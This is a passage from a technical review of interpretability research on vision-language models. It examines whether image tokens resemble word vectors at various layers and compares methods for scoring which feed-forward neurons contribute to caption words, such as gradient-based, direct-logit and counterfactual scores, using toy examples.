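Suppose vectors have three dimensions, and the input vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "horse", (0, 1, 0) for "boat" and (0, 0, 1) for the fragment "igh". Suppose also that every image token has a large third component, whatever the picture shows. A horse patch might give (2, 0, 6) and a boat patch (0, 2, 6). The nearest word to both is "igh", with a cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.32 for the correct word. Yet a first-layer neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) gets an input of 2 from the horse patch and 0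 from the boat patch, so the language model can distinguish the patches in its first layer even though the nearest-word test returns "igh" for both.

Comparing the projector's output with the model's input vectors is also questionable. An input vector represents a word before the model has processed any context. A few layers later, the vector at "horse" in "a brown horse in a field" is quite different. The projector is trained to help the model produce correct captions, and that objective doesn't require its output to resemble input vectors rather than vectors from later layers.

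### The same test on newer models

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeated the nearest-word test with a stricter criterion in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They took image tokens from inside an object's labelled outline and checked whether the exact label was among the five most similar input words. This was true of about 2 percent of these tokens at the input. The share rose over the next few layers and levelled off at around 10 percent after layer 7.

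They also found that about 40 percent of LLaVA's image tokens carry almost no information about the particular image. Some of these are nearly identical from one image to the next, and one such group is closest to "igh". Deleting the largest uninformative group, about 30 percent of all image tokens, raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other image tokens lowered it to 50.1. If BEIT's tokens are similarly uneven, averaging over all 196 patches would dilute the information in the useful ones, although Schwettmann and colleagues also plotted the best-scoring patch for each image.

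The outcome also depends on the language model. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projectors for nine combinations of three image encoders and three language models. An image token passed if GPT-5 judged that any of its five nearest input words was related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. With OLMo-7B as the language model, 34 to 62 percent of image tokens passed from the input onwards. With Qwen2-7B, fewer than 20 percent passed at any layer. Much of the difference from Fan and colleagues' 2 percent comes from the looser criterion, but that criterion was the same for all nine combinations, so the difference between OLMo and Qwen2 is probably real. A null result from GPT-J may therefore reflect GPT-J's input vectors more than projectors in general.

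### Reading image tokens with the output vocabulary

Another way to read an image token is the logit lens, which multiplies the token's residual stream vector at every layer by the word-scoring matrix, as researchers do with a neuron's output weights. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 170 COCO images that each contained a fairly large object. For each image, they found the layer at which the most tokens on the object decoded to its correct name. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, counting the input as a layer, and an average of 23.7 percent of the object's tokens decoded correctly there. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29, but only 6.5 percent of tokens decoded correctly.

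Some of the decoded words were more specific than the object labels. The tokens for a patterned sweater included "swe", "diam" and "cross". The first two are presumably fragments of "sweater" and "diamond". Scoring only exact object names misses these words, so the 23.7 percent figure probably understates how much of the picture was readable.

This seems to put the translation about three quarters of the way through the model, but the logit lens works better on late layers than early ones because its word-scoring matrix normally takes vectors from the last layer. It also tends to return the word that should come next. For example, when Krojer and colleagues gave a model a picture containing written words, the logit lens returned "potato" at an image token where their own method returned "couch".

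The depth at which image tokens become readable as words also varies by object. In the examples in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards, while tokens on a hat and a bowl decode to the right nouns in the earliest layers.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tried to avoid the logit lens's bias towards late layers. Following LiMBeR's design, they connected a CLIP encoder to the 26-layer language model Gemma-2-2B with a linear projector, and trained only the projector. They then applied sparse autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma's text activations. At each layer they measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the image tokens, how many of its features were active, and whether any of the three strongest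 features had a description matching the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18, which again suggests late alignment.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in Gemma but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the image tokens never came to resemble text by these measures. They then changed the projector's training so that it also penalised image tokens that the text autoencoder could not reconstruct. With this change, image tokens matched text features from the start in every language model they tested. The late alignment in Gemma therefore depends on the projector's training objective and is not forced by the language model.

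Reconstruction error may also exaggerate the mismatch in early layers. Krojer and colleagues found that image token vectors often have norms 10 to 100 times those of text tokens in the models they trained. An autoencoder fitted to text could reconstruct such vectors badly even if they point in a meaningful direction.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues' method compares image tokens with words in context instead of single input words. They ran about three million short descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through each language model and stored the vectors for individual words from up to eight layers. For each image token, the method finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which can come from a different layer than the image token.

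Across the nine combinations and six existing models, GPT-5 rated 68 percent of image tokens as interpretable with the new method, averaged over layers, compared with 32 percent for the nearest-input-word method and 24 percent for the logit lens. The new method's figures were high even at the input.

Image tokens at the input were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the language model, often layers 8 to 16. With the image encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches came from layer 8 in OLMo-7B and from layer 16 in Qwen2-7B, in the latter case whichever layer the image token was taken from. The older methods did worse because they compared image tokens with input words, which come too early in the model, or with the output vocabulary, which comes too late.

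Two of the checks are relevant to LiMBeR. With OLMo and CLIP, replacing the three-layer projector with a linear one changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 72.3 percent. Image tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were about as interpretable as those from encoders trained on captions. This makes it less likely that the 2023 result was due to the lack of language in BEIT's training, although DINOv2 and BEIT are different networks.

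The 68 percent figure rests on a lenient criterion, however. An image token counted as interpretable if one of five words fitted, even if that word referred to something elsewhere in the picture. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdict in 84.4 percent of 1,020 cases. As a baseline, GPT-5 rated about 12 percent of tokens as interpretable when the projector had completed only 100 of its 12,000 training steps. The figures were also lower in some larger models, at 33 to 35 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers did not test whether the meaning they read from an image token affects what the model writes.

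Image features seem to resemble words because the projector is trained on captioning. When Krojer and colleagues trained it only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34.2 points, and those that were still interpretable mostly matched generic words such as "upper" and "background".

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) also found early alignment, but worked in the opposite direction, from words to images. The researchers took the vector for a word at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its image tokens pointed in a similar direction at that layer. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. At layer 1, it recognised more than 50 percent of the animals and activities and 70 percent of the seasons. However, it had been told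 the category, and would get a quarter of the seasons right by guessing. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. A failure may mean only that the method didn't find a suitable image, so the results set a lower limit on alignment.

Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) found some evidence on the other side in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*. When they adapted a model to images from specialised fields such as dermatology and agriculture, it got better at the task, but the projector's output did not carry more of the relevant visual attributes, even when they trained only the projector. An image token can resemble the word "skin" even if the language model still has to identify the skin condition.

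The 2023 conclusion is too strong as a general statement, because these results show that projectors can output vectors that resemble words in context, though rarely single input words. None of the later studies tested GPT-J with BEIT, so it is unknown whether LiMBeR's projector does this.

### What happens without an image encoder

All the models discussed so far receive features that a separate encoder has already organised. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) compares these models with models that have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu take in image patches after only light processing. Chameleon converts the image into 1,024 discrete codes, which it handles much like text tokens.

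The researchers used 1,240 images of 31 concepts. At each layer, they averaged the image tokens and trained a linear classifier to identify the concept from the average. Random guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the classifier was right 94.2 percent of the time at the language model's input. In Gemma 4 12B, accuracy was 8.4 percent at the input and reached 95.5 percent at layer 21 of 48. Accuracy rose from 23.5 to 92.6 percent in EVE and from 9.7 to 91.3 percent in Fuyu. In Chameleon, it also started low, but it peaked at layer 8 and then declined.

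The early layers of these models also organised images much as the early layers of DINOv2 do, while Qwen3-VL's input most resembled DINOv2's layer 19. Ogata and Nakashima call these layers of the language model a "virtual encoder" because they do work that other designs give to a separate network. A classifier trained on labels can show that a concept is present, but not whether it is in the form of a word. There is some evidence that it is in Gemma 4 12B, where the main directions of variation in the image tokens overlapped most with those of text at layer 19. The overlap was 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.06 for random directions. In Chameleon it never rose above 0.091, so image tokens don't seem to need to become more text-like for the model to use an image.

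To find out how long the model needs its image tokens, the researchers added strong noise to all of them after one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. Always giving the more common answer would score 64.5 percent. In Gemma 4 12B, noise at any layer up to 22 reduced accuracy to about that level. With noise at layer 23, accuracy was around 94 percent, and from layer 24 on it was at least 95 percent. Doubling or halving the noise strength did not change where accuracy recovered. By layer 23, the information needed for the answer had already passed to other positions.

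In a test with 124 images and a yes-or-no question, Chameleon's accuracy was 87.1 percent without noise. Noise up to layer 7 reduced it to 64.5 percent, and it recovered between layers 8 and 11. But a caption that mentions the colour of a saddle might draw on image tokens at other layers.

### PaliGemma and image tokens that hardly change

In models with an encoder, image tokens often change little as they pass through the language model. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examined this in PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 language-model layers and 1,024 image tokens. Most experiments used 100 to 200 images. Image tokens stayed very similar from one layer to the next up to layer 10. Similarity then fell gradually, to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Attention from the final position to the image tokens peaked at layer 16, counting from 0. The researchers conclude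 that the model processes the text first and retrieves the image content late.

They also copied the image tokens' activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. This hardly changed the predicted word probabilities, with an average KL divergence of 0.20 (zero means identical distributions). When they copied the text tokens' activations in the same way, the average was 34.23. This contrast is less informative than it looks because the text tokens include the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Replacing that position's activations with early ones near the end of the model destroys the prediction almost by definition.

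The figure of 0.20 may mean that the image tokens need little processing, or that the last layers use little information from them. Copying the same early activations into the middle layers caused a larger change, 0.89 on average, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The attention figures are averages per token, so with 1,024 image tokens, a small average can still add up to a large share of the total.

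Image tokens change more in some language models than in others. In Krojer and colleagues' models with a frozen language model, the tokens' similarity to their input state stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers in many cases. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 by the end.

### Where a translating neuron could act

A neuron that acts at an image token is useful only in a limited range of layers. The image content must already be in a form that the neuron's input weights respond to, and attention in some later layer must still read from that token. Both limits differ between models.

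| Model | When image content is available at image tokens | When later positions draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | From the input, judged by words in context | Mostly from layer 11, especially layers 15–24 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Probably from the input | Attention peaks at layer 16 of 0–17 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Builds up to a peak at layer 21 | Up to about layer 23 |
| Chameleon | Builds up to a peak at layer 8 | Around layers 8–11 |

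To find out when LLaVA draws on image content, Neo and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the object's image tokens and their neighbours while the model answered 100 questions about objects. Blocking this attention in layers 1–10 had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15–24 reduced performance to 82 percent of normal, a larger drop than for any other range. With it blocked in every layer, performance was still 67 percent of normal. The model may have guessed some answers, but information can also travel through other tokens in the prompt, so neurons could act at those tokens too.

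Which image tokens matter is less clear. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens on and around an object, about 33 of 576, with an average token. LLaVA then stopped mentioning the object in 72 percent of the descriptions that had named it, compared with 2 percent when they replaced 40 random tokens. This suggests that the relevant neurons are active where the object is. But in Kravets and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B model with a CLIP encoder, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the object's bounding box only 20 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for DINOv2. A neuron's heatmap may therefore miss the object because of the encoder, even if the neuron responds to the right concept.

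The size of a feed-forward layer's output is a poor guide to where translation happens. In PaliGemma-3B, the largest feed-forward changes to image tokens come in the final layer, too late to affect the next word. GPT-J's highest-scoring neurons are mostly in layers 5–10 of 28, early enough for attention to pass on their output. The late "church" neurons that Pan and colleagues found at the final position (layer 29 in InstructBLIP and layer 31 in their LLaVA) could instead act on image content that attention has already brought there.

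Feed-forward neurons at image tokens may not be essential in every model. Fan and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which feed-forward layers had no effect at image tokens. Its average benchmark score was 51.4, against 52.7 for the normal model. The loss was greater on tasks that require locating objects, where the score fell from 54.0 to 50.6. Versions in which image tokens skipped the first few layers did as well as the original or slightly better. During retraining, other parts of these models may have learned to do what the neurons did, so the results don't show how much the original model relies on them. In Gemma 4 12B, skipping the early layers would presumably do far more damage, because those layers build the model's representation of the picture.

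If LiMBeR's projector already produces something like GPT-J's vector for "horse" in the middle of a sentence, GPT-J's horse neuron, L14.u2019, may do for pictures just what it does for text, and the translation from visual to linguistic form happens before it. If the projector's output is unlike any text, the layers before L14 must do more of the translation. Comparing LiMBeR's image tokens with GPT-J's vectors for words in context would help distinguish these cases.

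## How researchers score a neuron's contribution to a caption word

GPT-J has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, each with a separate activation at every one of the 196 image tokens, so about 90 million activations could have contributed to one caption word. Researchers can measure a contribution by setting one activation to zero, running the model again and seeing how far the word's logit falls. This fall, called the total effect, includes whatever later layers do with the neuron's output. Running the model 90 million times for each picture is impractical, so researchers use attribution scores, which estimate every neuron's contribution from one or two runs.

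Some scores estimate a neuron's total effect on a word, including any effect through later layers. Others calculate only the direct effect, which is what the neuron adds to the word's logit through the residual stream, without passing through later layers. The choice matters for captions because a neuron at an image token has no direct effect on the next word.

### Activation times gradient

Schwettmann and colleagues estimate the total effect at an image token. They let GPT-J caption the picture and take the first noun, or its first token if it has several. With y_c as that token's logit and Z as the neuron's value at one image token, the score is

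g = Z × ∂y_c/∂Z

The gradient ∂y_c/∂Z is the rate at which the logit changes as Z changes. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing the neuron would lower the logit by Z times the rate:

y_c(Z) − y_c(0) ≈ Z × ∂y_c/∂Z

A neuron therefore scores highly if it is strongly active and the logit is sensitive to it. One backward pass, which training uses to compute gradients, gives every neuron's score. Schwettmann and colleagues call this score a rough heuristic.

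The score only roughly estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron were removed. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the logit changes with that activation, and this rate can change as the activation falls. Suppose a neuron has activation 2 and feeds a later neuron whose input is that activation minus 0.5. The later neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so its activation is 1.5. Each unit of that activation adds 1.2 to the logit of "horse". The earlier neuron's score is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. But removing it lowers the later neuron's activation from 1.5 to 0, so the logit falls by only 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

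Integrated gradients fixes this but takes more computation. It scales the activation up from zero in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. In this example, the later neuron is inactive for the first quarter of the range, so the average gradient is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. Multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the correct 1.8.

How well the shortcut works depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares activation times gradient with integrated gradients on text tasks, ranking whole attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of neurons. The two methods did almost equally well on four tests of subject–verb agreement. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, where higher is better, and activation times gradient scored 0.14 on every one. Captioning may resemble either kind of task, and results for whole heads and layers may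 not carry over to neurons.

Schwettmann and colleagues also define Z as the neuron's value before the GELU function. This hardly matters for strongly active neurons, but it gives the score the wrong sign for some negative values of Z. At Z = −1, the activation after GELU is about −0.16, so the neuron's real contribution is roughly −0.16 times the gradient with respect to that activation. The score is instead about +0.08 times the same gradient, because GELU slopes downwards at that point. The error is unlikely to change which neurons rank highest.

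Even the highest scores are small. Schwettmann and colleagues list the top 20 entries for each of seven photographs, and the largest value is 0.0214, for L7.u15772, whose decoded tokens include "animals", "kittens" and "mammals". If the scores are in logits, as the formula implies, removing this neuron at that image token would change the odds of the noun by about 2 percent. The 20 entries for that photograph add up to 0.15, which would change the odds by about 17 percent if their effects don't overlap. Fifteen of the 20 are at the same image token. The entries also cover very different things, since neurons for aircraft, boats and insects are all in the top five.

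Some neurons score highly for almost any picture. L9.u15864, which decodes to "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of the seven photographs. It may help GPT-J write captions in general without carrying information about what the pictures show. Researchers can't distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to an object in the picture if they calculate its score from a single picture.

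### The contribution straight to the word's logit

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, the published version of their study, use a score that needs no gradients. They start by writing out the residual stream at the last position as a sum over all L layers:

h(L) = h(0) + Σ a(ℓ) + Σ m(ℓ)

Each m(ℓ) is a sum over neurons, with activations o_i and output weights v_i, so multiplying by the word vector w_t splits the logit of token t into separate terms:

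logit(t) = w_t · h(0) + Σ w_t · a(ℓ) + Σ_ℓ Σ_i o_i(ℓ) × (w_t · v_i(ℓ))

Pan and colleagues use each neuron's own term as its score:

s = o_i(ℓ) × (w_t · v_i(ℓ))

A neuron's direct score for a word is the product of the dynamic coefficient and the static score that Geva and colleagues described for text models. In the toy model with the words "horse" and "boat", the neuron had an activation of 2 and a static score of 2.5 for "horse", so its direct score was 5, which equals the increase in the word's logit. The formula also works for gated layers if o_i is the product of both terms.

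Like the toy model, the derivation leaves out normalisation, which in LLaMA-type models divides the final vector by a single number and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division scales every neuron's score equally, so leaving it out doesn't change their order, but leaving out the learned weights might.

The decomposition does not show where a neuron's activation came from. A neuron at the last position may have a high score because attention has brought it information about the picture, or because the preceding words make the next one likely. Pan and colleagues score every noun in the caption. In LLaVA's caption "a church with a steeple, surrounded by snow", they score "snow" after the model has already written about a church and a steeple. Schwettmann and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the first noun.

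The score is also for a single token, which may be only a fragment of the noun. When a noun has several tokens, Pan and colleagues score the first. For a figurine that LLaVA described as possibly a toy, the highest-scoring neuron for "toy" decodes to variants of "to". Another of the top five decodes to "to", "into" and a Chinese character meaning "to", so it probably has more to do with prepositions than with toys. For "knife", InstructBLIP's top neuron decodes to "kn" and "Knight".

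Individual entries in these lists also need checking. For a photograph of a motorcycle, the published appendix lists the same neurons and scores for InstructBLIP as for LLaVA, including neurons in layers 34 and 36. InstructBLIP's language model has only 32 layers, so the InstructBLIP entries must be a copying error.

Pan and colleagues present their method as more efficient because it doesn't use gradients. Avoiding gradients does save memory and computation, but the gradient method needs only one backward pass to cover all neurons.

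### Two neurons on one route

The two scores can differ even when both are correct. Suppose neuron A is active at an image token that shows a horse. Later attention layers carry its output to the last position, where each unit of A's activation raises neuron B's activation by 0.5. Each unit of B's activation adds 1.2 to the logit of "horse". If A's activation is 2 and B's is 1.5, then A contributes 1.0 of B's activation and other sources contribute 0.5.

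| | Neuron A (image token) | Neuron B (last position) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0 | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gradient score | 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Fall in logit if removed alone | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Removing both neurons lowers the logit by 1.8, because A affects the logit only through B. Each gradient score is exactly right for its neuron alone, but adding the two gives 3.0 because the sum counts A's contribution twice.

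The direct score attributes the whole contribution to B and none to A, although removing A would take away two thirds of what B adds to the logit. It can identify B as the neuron that writes "horse" into the output, but it cannot find A, which a researcher needs to trace how information about the horse leaves the picture. Neither score shows that A works through B. Wang, Hu and Jiang, in *From Heads to Neurons*, criticise neuron rankings for scoring neurons in isolation and so missing such links.

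Neurons' scores can also add up to less than their combined effect. If two neurons each provide enough input to fully activate a third, removing either one changes almost nothing and both get low gradient scores, but removing both may remove the word from the caption.

### Adding activation to the direct score

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to include indirect effects without calculating gradients. Their method, NAM, starts from the same product of activation and static score. It then keeps a neuron's contribution to a word only if no other word in the vocabulary gets a larger contribution from that neuron, and otherwise sets it to zero. The final score combines this value s with the plain activation a:

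score = max( exp(s) / Σ exp(s), exp(a) / Σ exp(a) )

Both sums run over all neurons in all layers, because a very active neuron probably influences later layers even if its direct contribution is small.

The weakness is that activation doesn't show which word a neuron supports. Suppose there are only two neurons. One contributes 2 to "dog" and has an activation of 1, while the other contributes 0 and has an activation of 4. The first gets 0.88 from its contribution and the second gets 0.95 from its activation, so the second ranks higher even though it adds nothing to "dog". The second neuron may support "dog" through later layers, but it may just as well support another word or suppress "dog".

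As written, the formula also sets a neuron's contribution to zero for every word except the one it contributes to most, even if another word is a form of the same word. For the caption "A girl is riding a horse", the top neuron is L23.u5318, whose decoded tokens begin with "horses", followed by "horse". Its contribution to "horse" would therefore be zero. Either the software treats forms of a word as one, or this neuron ranks first only because of its activation.

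Fang and colleagues developed NAM for GILL and NExT-GPT, models that generate pictures as well as text. For a generated picture, they replace the word vector with weights for how much each coordinate of the final vector matters to the part of the picture containing the object. The top neurons for writing "dog" only partly overlapped with those for drawing a dog.

### Comparing the picture with an edited copy

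None of these scores shows whether a neuron would be just as active without the object. Sato and Takagi (2025) add this comparison in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, using MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to Llama-2-7B.

To find neurons for "bear", researchers remove the bear from the photograph with inpainting software, which fills the gap from its surroundings. They run the model on both versions and keep each neuron whose activation at one or more image tokens is higher with the bear present by more than a set threshold. They then calculate activation times gradient for the word "bear", as Schwettmann and colleagues do, and keep only the neurons that score above another threshold.

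The first stage should rule out a neuron that promotes "bear" for every picture, because its activation barely changes, and the second should rule out a neuron that responds to fur but has no effect on the word. Passing both stages is therefore better evidence that a neuron translates visual features into words than passing either one alone.

However, inpainting an object also replaces detailed texture with a smoother area, so a neuron that responds to texture or edges rather than the object can pass the first stage. The second stage removes such a neuron only if it has little effect on the word. Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each photograph. For one airplane photograph, the gradient threshold was 0, so the second stage excluded only neurons with scores of zero or below.

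The method requires pictures whose captions mention the object before it is removed from the picture but not after. Sato and Takagi ended up with 90 examples, three for each object. This selection favours cases where the model relies on the object itself. If a caption still mentions a surfboard after the surfboard is removed, perhaps because there is a wave, the picture is excluded.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also compare a picture with an altered version, but they score neurons over the whole caption rather than for a particular word. They generate pictures of a concept with Stable Diffusion, then locate the patches that show it and replace them with random noise inside the image encoder. They average each neuron's activation over all the words of the caption and subtract the average for the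 altered picture. For each concept, they collect the 100 neurons with the largest difference in each picture and favour those that recur across pictures. This lets them study "fire hydrant", which a score for a single token can't represent.

The disadvantage is that the two captions contain different words. For one picture, LLaVA-NeXT wrote "a dog swimming in the water" before the change and "water with ripples" after it. A neuron that is active whenever the model has just written "dog" would show a large difference even if it never responds to image features. Feeding the model the same caption in both runs would remove this problem.

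### Activation statistics that ignore the output word

Another group of methods measures only how active a neuron is on a certain kind of input. In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to a domain, such as medical images or remote sensing. According to *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024), they measured how often a neuron's activation is above zero.

Huang and colleagues looked for neurons specific to one type of input, such as images or text, and found this measure too limited. They combined it with the mean and maximum activation and two averages weighted by attention, calculating each over the tokens of one type.

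Neurons can rank very differently depending on whether they are scored by how often they are active, their mean activation or their maximum activation. Suppose a picture has 64 image tokens. One neuron has activation 0.1 at every token, and another has activation 20 at four tokens and 0 at the rest. The first is active at 100 percent of the tokens, with a mean and a maximum of 0.1. The second is active at about 6 percent, with a mean of 1.25 and a maximum of 20. Scoring by how often a neuron is active ranks the first far higher, although the second is much more likely to detect a small object.

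These methods are useful for studying how a model divides its neurons between kinds of input, but they cannot identify a translating neuron because their scores do not depend on the caption. A neuron that is active on every picture but does not influence any noun could rank first.

### Why the top neurons are in different layers

Schwettmann and colleagues found that most of the top 100 neurons for each picture were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Pan and colleagues found theirs mainly in the higher layers of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, which is built on LLaMA-2-7B. Each result agreed with some earlier studies of text models.

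The models differ in size, training and image encoder, so any of these could be responsible. But several researchers have applied both scores to the same model, and the difference remains:

| Model | Layers | What the comparison covers | Gradient score | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (LLaMA-2-13B) | 40 | Top three neurons for one church | 9, 20, 24 | 31, 34, 39 |
| InstructBLIP | 32 | Top three neurons for one church | 4, 17, 28 | 21, 27, 29 |
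| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32 | Top three neurons for one church | 13, 15, 19 | 25, 29, 31 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32 | Top neuron for "kite" | 4 | 31 |
| Janus-Pro | 30 | Top neuron for "kite" | 6 | 29 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 | 90 examples | Mostly earlier layers | Mostly the final layer |

The first three rows come from Pan and colleagues, the next two from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, and the last from Sato and Takagi. Only the last row covers more than one example. Together, the rows are fairly good evidence that the location of the top neurons depends on the choice of score as well as the choice of model.

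A neuron at an image token can affect the caption word only through attention in later layers, so its gradient is exactly zero in the final layer and likely to be small in any layer after the model stops attending to the image. At the last position, a neuron in an early layer may have a large influence through the dozens of layers that follow, but the direct score leaves this influence out. The score favours neurons in late layers, whose output weights are more likely to be in the form that the word-scoring matrix uses.

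The comparison in MiniGPT-4 is flawed, though, because Sato and Takagi averaged both scores over the image tokens, whereas Pan and colleagues designed theirs for the last position. At an image token, their formula does not measure a direct effect on the next word. When Sato and Takagi then added noise to the selected neurons at image tokens, those in the final layer could not have changed the next word, so the test was biased against the direct score.

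The scores differ in the input position they use and the type of effect they measure. Calculating activation times gradient at the last position would separate these two factors. If the top neurons were still in early layers, the exclusion of indirect effects would explain most of the disagreement. If they moved to late layers, the difference in position would explain it.

Read carefully, Schwettmann and colleagues' result for layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J shows where neurons at image tokens most influence the first noun, though they infer from it that translation happens in the earlier part of the model. Likewise, Pan and colleagues' late neurons are those that write the word most directly. In a single model, early neurons could extract "horse" from the picture and late neurons could turn it into output, as A and B do in the example.

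### How well the decoded tokens fit the picture

The gradient score does not use a neuron's decoded tokens, so checking whether those tokens match the picture is an independent test. Schwettmann and colleagues took the top 100 neurons for each photograph, decoded ten tokens from each neuron, and compared the resulting lists with the picture using CLIPScore and with human captions using BERTScore. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs, matching each picture with another picture's neurons.

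| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens, shuffled pairs | 21.74 | 0.3627 |
| Decoded tokens, correct pairs | 23.43 | 0.3848 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.5251 |

The correct pairs score higher than the shuffled ones, so the neurons' words are related to the image. Their CLIPScore is nearly as high as that of GPT-J's own captions. However, the annotators' nouns in the nearest-word test scored 27.89, and the decoded tokens cover only about a quarter of the distance from the shuffled baseline to that score. Schwettmann and colleagues also report the highest score for each image, so the result describes the best matches rather than a typical top neuron.

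The test also leaves out roughly half of the high-scoring neurons because they failed the dictionary-word filter. That filter checks spelling, not meaning. For example, L9.u3561, a top-20 neuron for three of the seven photographs, decodes to mostly ordinary words with no obvious theme: "mix", "CRC", "critically", "gulf" and "mechanically". The filter would also cause problems in models with more multilingual vocabularies, such as LLaVA, whose "church" neuron decodes partly to German.

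A neuron that decodes to fragments rather than words may still be meaningful, because decoding ignores the later layers, a simplification that Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge. For example, decoding a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-J may return fragments because the vector it writes resembles no word, but a neuron in layer 12 may respond to that vector by making "horse" more likely in the caption.

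Depth only partly explains the unreadable tokens in the published lists. All four entries from layers 1 and 2 decode to fragments, numbers or punctuation. But many from layers 5 to 9 are easy to read, while L18.u15557, in layer 18, decodes to "imer", "ohan" and "ellow".

A better way to interpret an early neuron would be to calculate its gradient for many candidate words and see which ones it raises most. This would include the effect of later layers, but it would require one backward pass per word.

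### When the selection method is also the test

Pan and colleagues compared their neurons with those chosen by the gradient method and by activation alone. For every noun, they took the ten highest-scoring neurons, decoded ten tokens from each, and measured how similar these were to the noun. They adapted the gradient method by taking each neuron's highest score over all image tokens. The BERTScores were:

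| Model | Activation alone | Gradient score | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |

The direct score does best in every model, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it identifies meaningful neurons more precisely. But the way the test is constructed favours this score. The score for "church" is high when a neuron's output weights have a large product with the word vector for "church", and decoding lists the words with the largest such products. A neuron selected for its product with "church" is therefore likely to have "church" among its decoded words, however it responds to the image. Selecting neurons by the static score alone, without showing the model any image, would probably do at least as well on this test.

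Fang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap when they leave the direct score out of a table of example neurons, because "its attribution score is exactly this probability". They still include it in their numerical comparison, where NAM scores highest. NAM contains the same product, so it shares part of the advantage, and its lead is small. In GILL, the decoded tokens' match with the input picture was 0.562 for NAM, 0.556 for activation alone, 0.543 for the direct score and 0.425 for activation times gradient. The first three figures each have a spread of about 0.04 to 0.05.

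Scoring neurons by activation alone worked well in GILL but badly in LLaVA, which suggests that the method's success depends partly on the language model. In LLaVA, the most active neuron for the church photograph decoded to an empty string, "1" and a hyphen, while the most active neurons in GILL decoded to words such as "animals" and "dogs".

Fang and colleagues also tested a causal method, which adds noise to activations and measures the change in output. It scored poorly, at 0.264, but they disturbed many neurons at once and divided the change evenly among them. Neurons in the same group therefore got the same credit whether or not they mattered, so the low score is weak evidence of how well removing neurons one at a time would work. Their version of integrated gradients, which scored 0.239, also scaled many neurons together.

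Much of the gap between the gradient and direct scores may come from neurons that decode to fragments. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods only on neurons that decode to readable words, as Schwettmann and colleagues had done. In LLaVA-NeXT, the BERTScores were 0.533 for the gradient method, 0.549 for the direct score and 0.560 for their own method, which uses no word vectors to select neurons. In Janus-Pro, they were 0.527, 0.530 and 0.534. Pan and colleagues tested different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the direct score's advantage over the gradient method was less than 0.02 here, compared with more than 0.1 in their test. The direct score is good at finding neurons with readable words, but comparing those words with the noun can't establish that the neurons also do more to put the noun in the caption.

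## Do these neurons respond to particular things in the image?

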